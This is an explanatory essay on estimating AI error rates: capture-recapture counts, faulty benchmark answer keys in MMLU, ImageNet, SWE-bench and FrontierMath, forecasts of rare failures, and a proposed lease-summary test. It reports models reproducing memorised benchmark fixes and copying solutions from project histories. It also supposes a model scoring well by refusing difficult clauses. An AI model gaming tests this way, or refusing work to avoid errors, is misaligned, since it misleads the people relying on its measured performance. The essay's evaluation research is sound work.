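The estimated total is 54 × 54 ÷ 39, or about 75. The reviewers found 69 different errors, so they would conclude that they had missed about six, when they had really missed 51. If neither could see any of the hard errors, the estimate would leave them all out.

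Estimating each kind of error separately would help, but only if reviewers found enough of the same hard errors to count. Choosing reviewers who work differently is more practical. For example, one could compare a report with its sources while the other recalculates its figures. But if each does only that check, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be much too high.

Two AI models make a poor pair for this purpose because they often choose the same wrong answer. They could produce nearly identical lists of errors, which would lead to an estimate that almost no errors were missed even if both models had missed many.

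### When the answer key is wrong

Most published failure rates come from benchmarks, which compare a model's answers with reference answers that people wrote. Some of the reference answers are wrong. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key make a model's progress look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's true failure rate on MMLU's sound questions falls from 5% to 1%, and the model loses the point on every faulty question. Its measured failure rate falls only from 11.2% to 7.4%, or by about a third, even though it now makes a fifth as many real errors. Nearly nine in ten of its remaining measured failures come from the answer key.

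*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled by hand. Of its 50,000 validation images, 11.1% had a wrong label. Of the 1,892 images on which all 66 image-recognition models in one group were marked wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% of these 1,892 were what people usually mean by a hard test picture, a clearly labelled picture of a single kind of object that no model could name.

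Researchers who make harder tests by keeping the questions that models fail also collect bad labels. In ImageNet-Hard, a test built this way, 32% of the images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only one percentage point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. An older paper, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), found larger changes when it ranked models only on the images that needed new labels.

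Two models that make different mistakes can help find bad labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. Their shared answer was sometimes wrong on carefully relabelled ImageNet images, and it differed from the official label 1.7 to 5.8 times as often on tests derived from ImageNet. If the models are equally good on both sets, the excess must come from wrong labels. This check would miss wrong labels that matched both models' answers.

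### The two coding benchmarks

Three experts reviewed each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. A model solves a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what it found.

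At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One test failed any program that lacked a function called "get_annotation", though a correct program could use another name or do without one.

If those 82 problems had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Their training data had evidently included parts of the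 benchmark. Bad tests had therefore lowered the scores while memorised answers raised them, and nobody could tell from the total how large either effect was.

OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks from it, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. In one task, the test required the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so a correct program would fail.

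OpenAI reached a similar verdict in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

Models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10 of those percentage points came from broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

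Both of OpenAI's audits probably missed some faults. In the first, engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed, but models would usually pass a problem whose tests accept bad code. In the second, the engineers and the agents reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so comparing their lists would reveal nothing about faults in the other 445 tasks.

### FrontierMath's corrections

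FrontierMath's answer keys were worse, even though mathematics problems with definite answers should have more reliable keys. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, saw an early sign of this when it tested GPT-5.2. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two problems and that several models should have received credit for solving one or both.

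In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and the final figure was higher. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, earlier human checks had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

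Scores rose sharply, though models kept roughly the same order. Digital Applied puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the hardest tier before the corrections (roughly 17 of 48 unpublished problems) and 72.5% afterwards (roughly 30 of 41). Epoch corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so the corrections would barely account for the increase even if GPT-5.5 had been right about all 12. Different test settings or luck may have contributed.

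AI reviewers found errors here that mathematicians had overlooked, but they can't guarantee that an answer key is now correct. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes a test with 99 problems that contain contradictions or lack a clear answer. The best model noticed the flaw in just under half of them. More computing power helped models solve sound problems but didn't help them spot flawed ones. Most of the models date from 2025, and an auditor would probably get better results by telling a model to look for faults.

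Researchers can sometimes check a model's answers without knowing the correct ones in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems that a model must prove or disprove in Lean, which checks the proofs automatically. A model can therefore get credit for solving a problem that no human expert has solved. But the translations of the problems into Lean can be wrong, and most other work has no such checker.

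### Predicting rare failures from small samples

Developers might avoid enormous tests if small ones could predict rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this with Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether any of, say, 90,000 requests would make a model give instructions for producing a dangerous chemical, when none of the first few hundred had.

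An ordinary test gives one result per request, safe or unsafe. The researchers instead measured the probability that each request would produce the unsafe answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They found that the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests, and that its logarithm shrank towards zero by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests causes a failure one time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 causes one one time in 100. The logarithm of the probability has halved, so the new probability is the square root of the old one. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will cause a failure one time in 10, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in three. A developer who had sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

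When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true probability of one in 100. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

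The method extends what a small test can show, but it assumes that the pattern continues. Jones and colleagues checked it on samples up to about a thousand times larger than the original, while popular chatbots answer billions of requests. They also drew both samples from the same source, so the results don't cover what happens when users start asking for something new. They suggest that developers keep measuring after release and update the forecast as requests come in.

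The method would be harder to apply to subtle errors. In most of these experiments, a program could recognise the unsafe answer by a particular sentence or a keyword such as "bleach". A program could also look up every citation in a database, so a developer could probably forecast invented references with this method. But a keyword search can't detect that a summary has left out a repair clause, and a forecast based on a checker that misses such omissions would miss them too.

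### A test on lease summaries

Researchers could test the whole forecast on one kind of task, such as summarising commercial leases. Property managers rely on these summaries, an omission can be expensive, and researchers can settle most disagreements about what a summary should contain by checking the lease.

The researchers would collect 4,000 leases and keep them out of training data. Once a year, the best available model would summarise all of them. Two property lawyers would separately compare every summary with its lease, and a third would settle their disagreements and recheck some of the verdicts they agreed on. At half an hour per summary, the two lawyers would need 4,000 hours in total, or a little over two years of full-time work for one person.

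The researchers would also mix in 200 summaries with known serious errors that earlier models had made. These would measure the lawyers' catch rate and help keep them alert when real errors became rare. Property managers would read the summaries without the leases and mark anything that looked wrong, which would show how many of the errors were obvious.

Suppose the two lawyers together catch three quarters of serious errors. Checking 4,000 summaries is then worth as much as checking 3,000 perfectly.

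| Serious errors the lawyers find | Share of these that managers notice | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Too few errors to measure | Fewer than one summary in 600 has a serious error, so the forecast has come true for this task |
| 2 to 29 | Any | Errors are uncommon, but the test doesn't settle whether they have gone |
| 30 or more | Much lower than in the first year | More than one summary in 200 has a serious error, and the errors have become harder to notice without disappearing |
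| 30 or more | About the same as in the first year, or higher | More than one summary in 200 has a serious error, and neither stage of the forecast has arrived |

The researchers should choose a deadline before they start, because no result could disprove a forecast that errors will "eventually" disappear. A deadline at the end of 2030 would allow a comparison with the MIT projection. They should also record the cause of each error. If nearly every error came from a different unusual clause, that would support the view that rare errors outlast common ones. If the same omission appeared in many leases, that would suggest that graders had been missing it during training.

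A model could do well on this test by refusing to summarise difficult clauses. The lawyers should count a refusal as a failure when the lease gives a clear answer, and report refusals separately.
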